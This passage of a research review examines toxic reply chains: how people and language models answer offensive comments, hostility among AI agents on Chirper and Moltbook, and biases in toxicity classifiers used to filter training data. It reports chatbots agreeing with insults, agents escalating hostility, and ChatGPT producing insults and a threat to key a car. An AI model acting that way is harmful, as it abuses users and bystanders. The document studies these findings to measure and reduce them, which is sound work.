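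People agreed with the comment in 42% of their replies to offensive comments and 13% of their replies to safe ones. Both models showed the same tendency less strongly, and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

The figures for people are probably somewhat high. A reply counted as agreeing even if only two of the five workers said it did. Baheti and colleagues also chose half of the threads because a classifier had rated the last human comment offensive, which favors threads where somebody joined in with an insult. The models wrote their replies after this selection, so it did not inflate their figures in the same way. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain the human pattern, because Reddit users also agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with inoffensive ones in 5 million threads labeled by classifiers.

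Baheti and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. If readers who disagree stay silent, a model trained on the replies would learn that agreement is a common response to offensive comments, even if most readers disliked them.

### Replies that offend only by agreeing

Suppose Bruno says that only an idiot would buy an induction hob, and a chatbot replies, "I know, right?" The reply has no rude words, but it takes Bruno's side against Ana. Baheti and colleagues call such replies contextually offensive. Most of the models' offensive replies were directly offensive, but a noticeable minority were offensive only because they agreed with an offensive message.

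Someone who agrees with an insult is joining in against the same target, so these replies do not fit the workplace spiral, in which the target retaliates. Across all the labeled threads, agreement was about four times as common as disagreement, so some of the clustering described in earlier sections may come from people joining in. Disagreement is harder to spot, though, because it is often sarcastic.

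Training a chatbot to be polite can reduce its direct insults without reducing its agreement with offensive comments. Facebook trained its chatbot Blender on 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then on about 5,000 polite conversations. Baheti and colleagues compared it with DialoGPT by having people judge both chatbots' replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment.

| Model | Offensive replies | Replies that agree | Replies that disagree |
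|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% |
| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| DialoGPT, retrained on safe and neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

Blender wrote about half as many offensive replies as DialoGPT but agreed more often, frequently with openings such as "I know right?" When the researchers retrained DialoGPT on replies that were both inoffensive and neutral toward the previous comment, offensive replies fell by 29% and agreement by 19% (last row). When they retrained it on inoffensive replies without regard to agreement, agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%, as measured by their classifier. Selecting training replies only for polite wording could therefore make a model more likely to agree with offensive comments.

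Later studies mostly score replies with Perspective or Detoxify, which rate the text of a reply on its own and so could easily miss this kind of offence.

### From text predictors to assistants

The best-known toxicity test of that period was RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues published in 2020. It gave a model the opening of a sentence from the web and measured how toxic the continuations were. Since the model was finishing one writer's sentence, the test could not measure how the model would answer another person.

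Baheti and colleagues used DialoGPT and a version of GPT-3, both text predictors without the post-training that today's assistants get. Their results show that models can learn to agree with offensive comments, but they are weak evidence of how an assistant behaves in 2026.

Early assistants could produce toxic text. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reports that ChatGPT produced more of it when asked to write a story or a conversation than when asked to provide information. Giving ChatGPT different roles through its "system" setting, where developers put standing instructions, also affected toxicity, but less than the content of the prompt did.

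There are three likely reasons a newer model answers an insult with an insult. It may have learned from threads that insults draw insults, which requires training documents that keep replies next to their parents. It may instead be matching tone. Most documents keep roughly the same tone throughout, so a model given angry text predicts best by continuing angrily, even if it has never seen a thread. A model can learn this even from the atomic format, because a long rant usually stays angry to the end. Finally, the prompt may instruct the model to be hostile or give it a hostile person to imitate.

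Researchers would need to train the same model with and without reply links to distinguish the links' effect from general tone matching. None of the studies below did this, but some can show whether instructions contributed to the model's replies.

### One hostile participant

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested the effect of provocation by running each conversation twice. They started from 200 civil posts on Reddit's main politics forum and had copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, continue each one in a four-message chain. They prompted the first copy to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The later copies had the same neutral prompt in both runs, to take part as an engaged user, so any consistent difference in their messages came from the first reply.

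Detoxify scored the toxicity of the later agents' messages from 0 to 1. When these agents could see the full transcript, their messages averaged 0.27 after a hostile reply and less than 0.001 after a constructive one. The table shows how the result changed with what the later agents could read.

| What the later agents could read | Average increase in toxicity | Toxicity of the final message after a hostile reply |
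|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Only the message they were answering | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| That message and a running summary | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Only a running summary | 0.01 | 0.03 |

This is good evidence that an insult can provoke a toxic reply from a model, and it rules out instructions to the later agents as the cause. It does not show whether GPT-4o mini learned the behavior from threads or from text in general.

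The conversations became less toxic toward the end. When agents could read the full transcript, the final message scored 0.14, well below the average of 0.27, so the messages just after the insult must have been more toxic. When each agent could read only the message it was replying to, the hostility had almost disappeared by the final message, as in the two-state chain for Twitter. With the full transcript, every later agent can still read the original insult, which probably explains why the effect lasts longer.

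A summary can also prolong the effect. None of the summaries reached Detoxify's threshold of 0.5, so a filter using that threshold would have passed them all. Yet when agents read a summary along with the message they were answering, the final message scored 0.15 instead of 0.02. The summary alone had little effect on average toxicity. Wang and colleagues argue that a summary can drop the insults but keep the sense of a fight. An assistant that stores notes about past conversations could have the same problem.

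The average increase of 0.27 probably reflects a mix of some very hostile replies and many civil ones. In the hostile runs with the full transcript, the most toxic 5% of later messages scored above 0.93. Detoxify may also have flagged civil replies that quoted or described the insult.

The increase was smaller in threads with many branches. When the agents could see the full thread, it was 0.11 in a tree where each message drew three replies and 0.02 in a shallower tree where each drew five. In a large tree, one insult is a smaller part of what the agents read. When the hostile agent posted several times in the three-reply tree, the increase rose to 0.23.

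Wang and colleagues also tested whether further training could weaken the reaction, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024. They trained it on about 4,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply from the hostile run and one from the same point in the constructive run, to prefer the constructive reply even when given the hostile conversation. The increase in toxicity fell from 0.13 to 0.06. When they also rewrote toxic messages and summaries before later agents could read them, it fell to 0.006.

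Post-training can therefore remove much of the pattern without changing the pretraining data, but it had less effect on the worst cases. After the extra training alone, the most toxic 5% of messages still scored above 0.78, down from 0.90.

### Models that imitate people

Prompts can also make a model toxic by giving it a person to imitate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models reply to political tweets in place of 1,186 real users during the 2024 US presidential election. They used large and small models from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3), Mistral and DeepSeek, released between 2023 and early 2025. Each model wrote some replies from a prompt that gave only the user's political leaning, and others from a prompt that gave the user's name, profile and 30 of their tweets.

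Given only a political leaning, every model produced very few toxic replies. Toxic replies became more common when the models were given the tweets, and Google's two models wrote them more often than the users, whose real replies were toxic about 5% of the time. The cut-off for toxicity was a Perspective score of 0.6.

The models answered the same tweets in both conditions, so the increase came from the added information about the user, not from a more hostile parent tweet. The prompt also described the 30 tweets as examples of the user's personality and tone and asked for a reply that fitted the profile. Tone matching and following these instructions could each explain the increase, and the study cannot separate them. It does show that a model can become toxic without any change in the message it is answering.

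Nudo and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the people they imitate. In most cases, the generated replies were more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt, and Gemini's were often more toxic than any of the prompt's 30 tweets. But people may be ruder when they reply to political tweets than in their other posts, so it is fairer to compare the generated replies with the users' real replies. In that comparison, the excess toxicity is clearest for Google's models.

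### Networks of AI agents

Some social networks consist almost entirely of AI agents, so researchers can observe how models respond to one another over long periods. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzes 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, where each agent usually starts with a "backstory" that sets its personality. The posts date from April 2023 to May 2024, so the models are much older than the assistants now in use.

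Of these agents, 31% posted something toxic at least once. This is a poor measure of how often an agent is toxic, because the average agent wrote about 220 posts. If every post had a 0.17% chance of being toxic, about 31% of agents would have at least one toxic post. The actual rate is higher if some agents wrote many toxic posts. In an earlier sample from the same site, *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) found that over 97% of the content scored below 0.5 for toxicity.

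In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) treated each post on Chirper as a stimulus and each comment as a response, and they report that toxic posts tended to draw toxic comments. Toxic agents on Chirper also tended to follow other toxic agents, though less than toxic people did on Twitter. On a scale from 0 (no tendency) to 1 (complete separation), Hashemi and Macy found 0.06 on Chirper, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 in the two sets of Twitter conversations that Saveski and colleagues studied. These figures measure who follows whom, so they don't show how agents reply to insults.

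Newer evidence from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, also shows hostility clustering. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a small OpenAI model to find comments that attacked another agent. Attacks made up 3.6% of comments under ordinary posts and 13.7% under hostile ones. They made up 25.9% of later comments when an early comment was hostile, and 11.1% otherwise.

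Long fights were rare. Most hostile comments got no reply, and most of the replies were neutral. Feng and colleagues interpret this as agents avoiding conflict, but only 0.5% of conversations on Moltbook reach a reply to a reply, so an agent that doesn't answer an insult may be treating it like any other comment.

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) covers a longer period on Moltbook, with 1.5 million comments up to early May. It measures negative sentiment, which includes complaints as well as insults. Replies to negative posts and comments were negative 29.7% of the time, compared with 17.4% for replies to neutral ones. When the researchers shuffled the replies at random, 19.6% of those under negative posts and comments were negative, so the overall frequency of negative comments does not fully explain the 29.7%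 rate.

The study found that 53% of replies to negative content were neutral, and concludes that agents tend to neutralize negativity and may be less emotionally contagious than people. But it has no human data of its own, and most human replies to toxic comments are also civil, so a majority of neutral replies does not set agents apart from people. The study's two rates are very close to the 30% and 18% that Saveski and colleagues found for toxicity on Twitter, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the measures differ.

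Ben chaabane and colleagues' figures also show that negativity did not escalate deeper in the threads. Negative comments made up 19.6% of direct replies to posts and 19.9% of replies further down. Neutral comments became more common with depth, as the researchers point out, but they replaced positive comments rather than negative ones.

Some of Moltbook's toxicity has little to do with provocation. *Form Without Function* (2026) sorted posts and comments into five levels of risk, and only 29.8% of toxic comments were under a post at the same level. This is compatible with clustering, since most toxic replies in the Reddit data also answered civil parents. Stronger evidence is that ten accounts produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious content, and their comments were unusually likely to be off topic. Those accounts seem to post the same kind of thing everywhere, like the rude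 people in the selection explanation.

The people who set up Moltbook's agents choose the models and write the instructions. None of these studies compares replies by the same model under different instructions, so they cannot show whether a reply reflects a habit the model learned or its owner's instructions. Wang and colleagues' controlled test is better evidence about the cause, though it probably uses an older model than many Moltbook agents do.

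### Assistants facing hostile users

An agent in a simulated thread plays a forum user, while an assistant that a customer insults is doing a different job, one its developers trained it for. The closest test of the assistant's situation is *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, in which Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University fed real disputes to "ChatGPT 4.0" one turn at a time. The model was already several generations old when the study appeared in 2026.

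ChatGPT became more hostile as the disputes went on. According to Euronews (2026), it eventually produced insults and threats, including a threat to key somebody's car. An assistant has no reason to threaten a user's car, so the model was probably writing as one of the people in the dispute. If so, some of the hostility came from the task, since a realistic reply to an angry neighbor may well be angry.

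Tantucci and Culpeper explain the result as a conflict between two kinds of training. Developers train the model to avoid rudeness in general, but it has also learned to imitate human conversation, in which people answer rudeness with rudeness. This explanation is plausible and combines reply links with tone matching. The insults changed the text the model was continuing but did not retrain it, and a new conversation would start without them. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* therefore overstates the result when it describes AI as able to "learn to seek revenge".

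None of these studies tests the leading assistants of late 2026 with a hostile user and no character to play. The older results suggest that such a test should last several turns, because ChatGPT's hostility grew over several turns and a single rude message may reveal little. The test should also check whether polite replies endorse insults aimed at someone else, as Blender's often did.

### From model output back to training data

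A second loop could operate between generations of models. Models write comments on forums, developers collect them, and the next models learn from them. For this loop to strengthen toxic reply chains, models would have to write a sizeable share of the replies and react to insults more strongly than people do. The training data would also have to keep those replies together with the comments they answer.

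A simple model shows how much each part matters. It starts from the 12-point gap on Twitter between replies to toxic and civil tweets. Let g be this gap in the text that trains one generation, f the share of replies that models write, and k the strength with which a model reproduces the gap it learned. If models reply equally often to toxic and civil comments, and people keep behaving as before, the gap in the next generation's text is:

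g′ = (1 − f) × 12 + f × k × g

If models copy people exactly (k = 1), the gap stays at 12 points, however many comments the models write. If models write 30% of replies (f = 0.3), the gap settles at about 15 points when they exaggerate it by half (k = 1.5) and at about 10 when they halve it (k = 0.5). The gap grows without settling only if f × k is at least 1, which at 30% would require models to more than triple the gap they learned. Human comments keep pulling the gap back toward 12 points as long as they make up much of the data.

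The studies above do not measure k, but they suggest that it depends heavily on the prompt. Nudo and colleagues' models were rarely toxic when given only a user's political leaning, but some were more toxic than people when given the user's tweets to imitate. Forum bots that imitate angry users could therefore widen the gap, while ordinary assistants that help people write comments could narrow it. The equation also leaves out the bots' effect on the people who reply to them. If hostile bots provoke these people, the human part of the data becomes more toxic too.

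Some evidence suggests that replies written by models can end up in training data. Feng and colleagues built their Moltbook collection from ten public datasets, one of which stores comments as nested trees, so developers who want agents' conversations can easily get them with the reply links intact. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the output of tools made by opponents of AI already reaches web-scale crawls. This shows that crawlers pick up unwanted material, but not how many ordinary forum comments come from models.

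Developers may be able to filter some bot-written text out of training data. Hashemi and Macy found that a commercial detector recognized posts on Chirper more easily over time. However, the agents there did not hide that they were bots, and a bot posing as a person on Reddit would be harder to detect.

Developers also deliberately add model-written text to training data, which can weaken the pattern. For example, Olmo 3's training data includes quiz questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit threads.

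None of these studies measures the share of forum comments that models write, or tests whether toxicity grows when successive models train on each other's replies. Such training could make models more hostile, but there is no direct evidence yet that it does.

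## How classifiers misjudge replies

Developers can't have people read billions of comments, so they need an automatic labeler to filter training data. Most labelers classify each comment without using the one it answers. Perspective is the usual example. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 29 of which used it to filter training data for language models.

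Perspective takes a short text and returns a score from 0 to 1, without any information about who wrote the text, whom they were answering or what that person had said. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, doesn't mention in its published documentation. Dolma keeps only comments of at least 500 characters, so Perspective would score most of them on their opening and miss an insult in the last line.

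The score is easy to misread because Jigsaw scaled it on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in that dataset are toxic, a toxic comment is four times as likely as a civil one to get that score. On a news site where 7.6% of comments are toxic, about 25% of those scoring 0.8 would then be toxic.

A labeler that reads a reply alone can miss one that offends only by agreeing, such as "I agree" under Bruno's remark about idiots. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from Wikipedia, where "Great argument!" appeared under a comment calling someone "inherently stupid". The labeler can also flag a harmless reply, such as "'Only an idiot'? That's no way to talk to her", which repeats Bruno's insult to object to it. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective labels counterspeech, meaning replies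 that argue against hate, as hateful.

### How often the parent changes the label

Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. Only one group saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). The group that saw the context labelled nine of these toxic and the other four non-toxic.

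Five percent is a large share given how few comments were toxic. The raters called 11 comments toxic without context and 16 with it, and only seven were on both lists, so nine of the 16 comments that were toxic in context looked civil alone. These numbers are tiny, and with three raters per comment in each group, some labels would have differed by chance. In a larger collection, raters also found more toxicity with context, calling 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic when they saw the parent comment, compared with 0.6% of another 10,000 when they did not.

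When context changed how toxic raters found a news comment, they usually found it less toxic. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed new raters 10,000 comments from the Civil Comments archive, each with its parent comment. Compared with the original ratings, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. Only 5.3% of comments switched between toxic and civil.

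One of these replies accused somebody of "innate bigotry and racism", and 70% of the raters who saw it alone called it toxic. A second group of raters also read the parent comment, which said that newcomers had destroyed the environment in their own country and were coming to do the same again. None of them called the reply toxic. But the second group came from a different pool, so the parent comments may not explain the whole difference.

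*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) studied tweets that the same annotators had labeled twice, three months apart. The annotators first saw each tweet alone, then with one to five earlier tweets. The label changed for 1,070 tweets (12%), and 81% of the changes were from toxic to civil. Many of those tweets used swear words only for emphasis.

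One of the three researchers reviewed every change and judged that the annotators had needed the context in 55% of cases. The other changes came from mistakes in one of the two rounds or from tweets too unclear to label either way. By that count, context mattered for about 6.6% of all tweets, close to the roughly 5% in the other two studies. The direction of the effect may differ because casual swearing is common on Twitter, while hostility between Wikipedia editors is more often veiled.

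Giving a classifier the parent comment helps little on average. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways and found no improvement. When Xenos and colleagues added the parent to the text they sent to Perspective, its errors fell for context-sensitive comments, but these were too rare to affect the overall result. They also trained a model to predict from a reply alone whether seeing the parent would change the raters' judgment. It scored 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A filter could use such a model to choose which replies to check against their parents.

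### Counterspeech in whole threads

For *ToxiREX*, the 2026 Reddit dataset, human annotators judged each comment within its branch and marked counterspeech separately. Three speakers of the relevant language labeled each of nearly 3,000 comments in six languages, and GPT-4o labeled about 125,000 more for training. In one thread, a user objects to Ukrainian refugees joining a Pride march in Poland. Another user asks whether a guest who witnesses a rape should keep quiet because it isn't his house. That reply could look appalling on its own, but the annotators labeled it counterspeech. They labeled the same user's last reply toxic because it calls the first user homophobic.

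Even when people could see the thread, they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged 0.42 for toxicity and only 0.19 for counterspeech.

GPT-4o also received the whole branch. For toxicity in English, it scored 0.74 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.52 for guessing in proportion to how common each label is. For counterspeech, it scored 0.95, but guessing scored 0.94 because counterspeech is rare and "no" is nearly always correct. GPT-4o is therefore too unreliable for a filter that needs to recognize replies objecting to an insult.

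### The end of Perspective

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and is not directly helping users move to another tool.

After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to score new comments as Saveski and colleagues or Avalle and colleagues did. Exact comparisons were already difficult because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without telling users. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts.

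Many researchers and developers will probably use language models instead. These models can follow a written definition of toxicity and read the parent comment, but they have their own bias.

### The word "you"

Yue found that language models often mistake addressing someone for being rude to them. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The table shows how often each labeler flagged news comments that most raters considered civil. The count of "you" includes related words such as "your" and "yourself".

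| Labeler | Civil comments flagged, no "you" | Civil comments flagged, four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify, set to flag as many comments as the majority | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

When Yue set each of the study's seven language models to flag as many comments as the raters did, all seven flagged civil comments with four or more "you"s 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. Longer comments contain more "you"s, but Haiku showed the same bias among comments of similar length.

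This bias makes threads appear to grow more toxic with depth, because replies address people more often than opening comments do. The word "you" appears in 23% of civil comments that open a thread and 61% of those at least six levels down. Toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points per reply level under Haiku's labels, or 4.7 points over five levels, but falls slightly under the raters' labels. When Yue compared comments with the same number of "you"s, Haiku's false alarms no longer rose with depth.

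### Changing only the pronouns

People who write "you" may also be disagreeing or asking pointed questions, so the word itself might not be what affects Haiku's labels. To test this, Yue used a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them" and "your" to "their" in the comments, changing nothing else. Haiku and Sonnet then labeled the original and edited versions, shuffled together.

In a sample of about 60,000 comments, 24,116 contained "you". Editing those comments removed 67% of the false rise with reply depth in Haiku's results and 73% of the rise in Sonnet's. Yue also applied the edit and its reverse to comments that fewer than a fifth of raters had called toxic. The table shows the share that Haiku flagged before and after each edit.

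| Edit | Replies at least two levels down | Opening comments |
|---|---|---|
| "You" becomes "they" | 28.4% → 19.5% | 22.7% → 19.9% |
| "They" becomes "you" | 9.8% → 14.6% | 17.0% → 22.1% |

Removing "you" eliminated the gap between deep replies and opening comments. Adding it raised the flag rate by about five points in both, so depth alone does not make Haiku flag more comments. Yue's explanation is that "you" deep in a thread usually means the person being answered, while in an opening comment it may mean readers in general.

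The rule sometimes produces clumsy grammar, which might have affected the labels. As a check, Sonnet paraphrased the deep replies twice, once with "you" and once in the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the first set and 18.1% of the second, nearly the same difference as before.

Some flags on comments containing "you" may be right. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" but not the version with "they". No rater had called the original toxic, but many readers would take it as an insult, and it is arguably ruder to say this to someone than about them. Nobody rated the edited comments, so the experiment cannot show how many of the flags that disappeared after the edit were mistakes.

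There is stronger evidence that the rise in classifiers' toxicity scores with reply depth is false, because raters who had seen the parent comment, and so knew whom each "you" addressed, found no rise either.

### Why showing the parent did not help

Showing the labeler the parent did not remove the false rise among replies, though it should have if replies looked aggressive only because the labeler couldn't see what they were answering. With the parent shown, Haiku's false rise grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, while Sonnet's stayed at about 1.4. Qwen had almost no false rise without the parent but developed one with it.

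The pronouns also explained less of the false rise when the parent comment was visible. Among replies where either comment contained "you", editing both comments removed only 25% of Haiku's false rise and 48% of Sonnet's. The rest came from exchanges in which both people address someone. In those exchanges, Haiku flagged 36% of civil replies one level down and 50% of those at least five levels down before the edit, and 30% and 41% after it. Haiku may be reacting to other features that make an exchange look like an argument, but the experiment does not identify them.

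Prompting Haiku differently did not reduce the false rise. Telling it that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the rise from 1.24 to about 1.5 points per level, and letting it reason at length before answering increased the rise to 2.07. Giving it eight labeled examples slightly improved its agreement with the raters but increased the rise by 0.29 points.

The bias is weaker in some other kinds of text. On news sites, Haiku flagged civil comments about 17 percentage points more often when they contained "you". On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, the difference was 3 to 8 points when Yue asked Haiku about the specific kind of abuse that raters had looked for there. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most messages address the other party, "you" made almost no difference. The bias may therefore matter less to developers who filter chatbot logs than to those who filter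 forums.

### Errors that follow the shape of a thread

Mistakes that are equally likely everywhere weaken a pattern, as they did with the reply risk ratio. Yue's formula separates these from mistakes that create a pattern. For the slope of toxicity with reply depth, it is:

labeler's slope − raters' slope = (T − F − 1) × raters' slope + A + B

T is the share of toxic comments that the labeler correctly flags, and F is the share of civil comments that it wrongly flags. A is the part of the labeler's slope that comes from changes in F with depth, and B is the part that comes from changes in T. If neither T nor F varies with depth, A and B are zero and the labeler's slope is (T − F) times the raters' slope. As long as T is larger than F, the labeler's slope is then flatter than the raters' but has the same direction. Only A and B can produce a rise where the raters found none.

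In Yue's numerical example, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and the labeler catches 80% of them at each depth. It wrongly flags 5% of civil comments at depth 0, and this rate rises by one percentage point per level to 11% at depth 6. The table gives the results as shares of all comments at each depth.

| Depth | Toxic and flagged | Civil but flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
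| 0 | 8.0% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 8.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% |

The labeler shows a rise of 0.9 points per level, although only its false alarms have changed. The first term is zero because the raters' slope is zero, and B is zero because the catch rate never varies, so A accounts for the whole rise. The labeler would still pass an ordinary check, because its agreement with the true labels is 0.58, compared with 0.43 for a single rater in the news data.

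Haiku's errors on the news comments are mostly of this kind. Its slope is 1.05 points higher than the raters', and 90% of the difference comes from false alarms becoming more common with depth. A standard correction for known error rates divides the labeler's slope by T − F, which corrects the first term but enlarges A and B. For Haiku, this increases the false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

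### What a filter would delete

A filter built on such a labeler deletes civil replies more often than civil opening comments. In the numerical example, it deletes 5% of civil comments at the top of a thread and 11% of those six levels down. If the mistakes are independent, a branch of seven civil comments has a 56% chance of surviving intact, compared with 70% if the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% at every level.

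Haiku would delete far more. It flagged 22.3% of the news comments, and its error rates imply that most raters considered about 78% of those civil. Suppose Dev had told Bruno, "You might change your mind if you compared your own bills." That sentence has four second-person words, which puts it in the group of civil comments that Haiku flags about half the time.

Hostile remarks about people outside the conversation would pass the filter more easily. When Yue changed "you" to "they" in toxic comments, the share that Haiku caught fell from 74% to 65%. The filtered text would therefore contain more talk about people relative to talk addressed to them. Training on it would give a model fewer examples of someone disagreeing politely with the person they are answering, which is what an assistant has to do with an angry user. Yue did not train models on filtered text, so the size of this effect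 is unknown.

Filtering with other classifiers would wrongly remove different comments. Detoxify flags civil comments at about the same rate at every depth in a thread, so its mistaken deletions would be spread more evenly. IMSYPP, a hate-speech classifier, flags civil comments less often as depth increases, so filtering with it would remove more of them from the top of a thread.

Testing a model with the same labeler that filtered its training text can hide the harm from the labeler's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers have used Perspective for both tasks. If a labeler passes "I agree" as a reply to an insult when it filters the data, it will also pass that reply when the model writes it.

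## Rules for filtering whole conversations

A conversation-level filter needs a labeler to find the toxic comments and a rule for what to do with them and the comments around them. The choice of rule matters even if the labeler never makes a mistake. Suppose a perfect labeler flags only Bruno's and Carla's comments in Ana's thread. The table shows the results of applying nine rules to the thread when it is stored as one dialogue per branch.

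| Rule | Procedure | Comments the model learns to write | Text before Dev's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the comment | Remove each toxic comment and keep the rest | Ana, Dev, Emil | Ana |
| Delete the subtree | Remove each toxic comment and everything beneath it | Ana, Emil | Reply removed |
| Cut the branch | Follow each branch from the root and stop before the first toxic comment | Ana, Emil | Reply removed |
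| Drop the thread | Remove any thread with a toxic comment | None | Reply removed |
| Drop the forum | Remove every thread from a forum with too much toxicity | None, if the cookery forum is over the limit | Reply removed |
| Break the links | Store each comment as a separate document | All five | Nothing |
| Mask the loss | Keep all the text, but don't train the model to predict toxic comments | Ana, Dev, Emil | Ana, Bruno |
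| Tag | Put a marker before each comment to show whether it is toxic | All five, with markers | Ana, Bruno, with markers |
| Rewrite | Replace each toxic comment with a polite version | All five, with Bruno and Carla now polite | Ana, polite Bruno |

Deleting the subtree and cutting the branch keep the same comments here, because Carla's and Dev's comments are both beneath Bruno's. The two rules differ on a flattened web page, where a filter that stops at the first toxic comment also loses Emil's remark about the clock, which was unrelated to the quarrel.

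Only masking and tagging keep Dev's patient reply directly after the insult he was answering. If developers delete only Bruno's comment, Dev's reply about his electricity bills seems to be an answer to Ana's question about pans.

### A million reply pairs

Yue's news comments can show how much text each rule would remove from a large corpus. Suppose a million reply pairs match them, with 7.6% of parents and 7.6% of replies toxic and a reply risk ratio of 2.39. If r is the toxic share of replies to civil parents, then:

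0.924r + 0.076 × 2.39r = 0.076

This makes r about 6.9%. The toxic share of replies to toxic parents is 2.39 times as high, or 16.4%.

| | Toxic replies | Civil replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic parent | 12,500 | 63,500 | 76,000 |
| Civil parent | 63,500 | 860,500 | 924,000 |

A filter can drop a pair because of the parent, the reply or both. With a perfect labeler, the four possible rules remove these replies:

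| Drop the pair if | Toxic replies removed | Civil replies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both comments are toxic | 12,500 | 0 |
| The parent is toxic | 12,500 | 63,500 |
| The reply is toxic | 76,000 | 0 |
| Either comment is toxic | 76,000 | 63,500 |

A filter meant to remove spirals can drop only the pairs in which both comments are toxic. This removes 12,500 toxic replies, a sixth of the total, because the rest answer civil comments. Dropping every reply to a toxic comment removes the same 12,500 and also discards five civil replies for each one, including the corpus's examples of people staying calm after an insult.

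Dropping a pair when its reply is toxic works best here. It removes all the toxic replies and keeps the 63,500 civil replies paired with the toxic comments they answer. But developers must then train the model to predict only the replies, or it will also learn to write the toxic comments.

Real labelers miss some toxic replies, and the clustering can survive as a result. When Yue set Detoxify to flag as many comments as the raters did, it caught 54% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3.8% of civil ones. If it makes these errors equally often under toxic and civil parents, dropping the replies it flags has this effect:

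| | Toxic share before filtering | Toxic share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to toxic parents | 16.4% | 8.6% |
| Replies to civil parents | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Ratio | 2.39 | 2.5 |

Both shares fall by about half, so the ratio between them hardly changes. A model trained on the filtered pairs would be exposed to fewer insults, but an insult would still make another one about two and a half times as likely.

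A filter has to be stricter with replies to toxic comments than with other replies to weaken the clustering itself. Another classifier in Yue's comparison, CardiffNLP's offensive-language model, caught 77% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 10.4% of civil ones. If developers used it only for replies to toxic parents and kept Detoxify for the rest, the toxic share of replies to toxic parents would fall to 4.7% and the ratio to 1.4. This would remove about 4,200 more civil replies. Using the stricter classifier on replies to civil parents too would remove another 57,000. These figures assume that parents are labeled toxic or civil without error, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

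### When one flag removes a thread

Dropping every thread that contains a toxic comment discards a lot of civil text, even with a perfect labeler. At the rates in the pair table, about half of all ten-comment threads would contain at least one toxic comment. The dropped threads would have nearly six civil comments for each toxic one.

False flags make this much worse. If a labeler wrongly flags a share F of civil comments, and its mistakes are independent, the filter keeps a civil thread of n comments with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. The table uses the error rates that Yue measured on news comments.

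| Labeler | Toxic comments caught | Civil comments flagged | Civil 5-comment threads that survive | Civil 10-comment threads that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, at its 0.6 threshold | 35% | 1.2% | 94% | 89% |
| Detoxify, set to flag as many comments as the majority | 54% | 3.8% | 82% | 68% |
| One rater per comment | 60% | 6.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65% | 18.8% | 35% | 12% |

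Even a human rater would remove half of the civil ten-comment threads from the corpus. Threads in which nobody writes "you" are more likely to be kept, because Detoxify and Haiku both flag comments without that word less often. Detoxify wrongly flags 2.6% of civil comments without "you", which would leave 77% of these ten-comment threads in the corpus. Haiku wrongly flags 12.1%, which would leave 28%.

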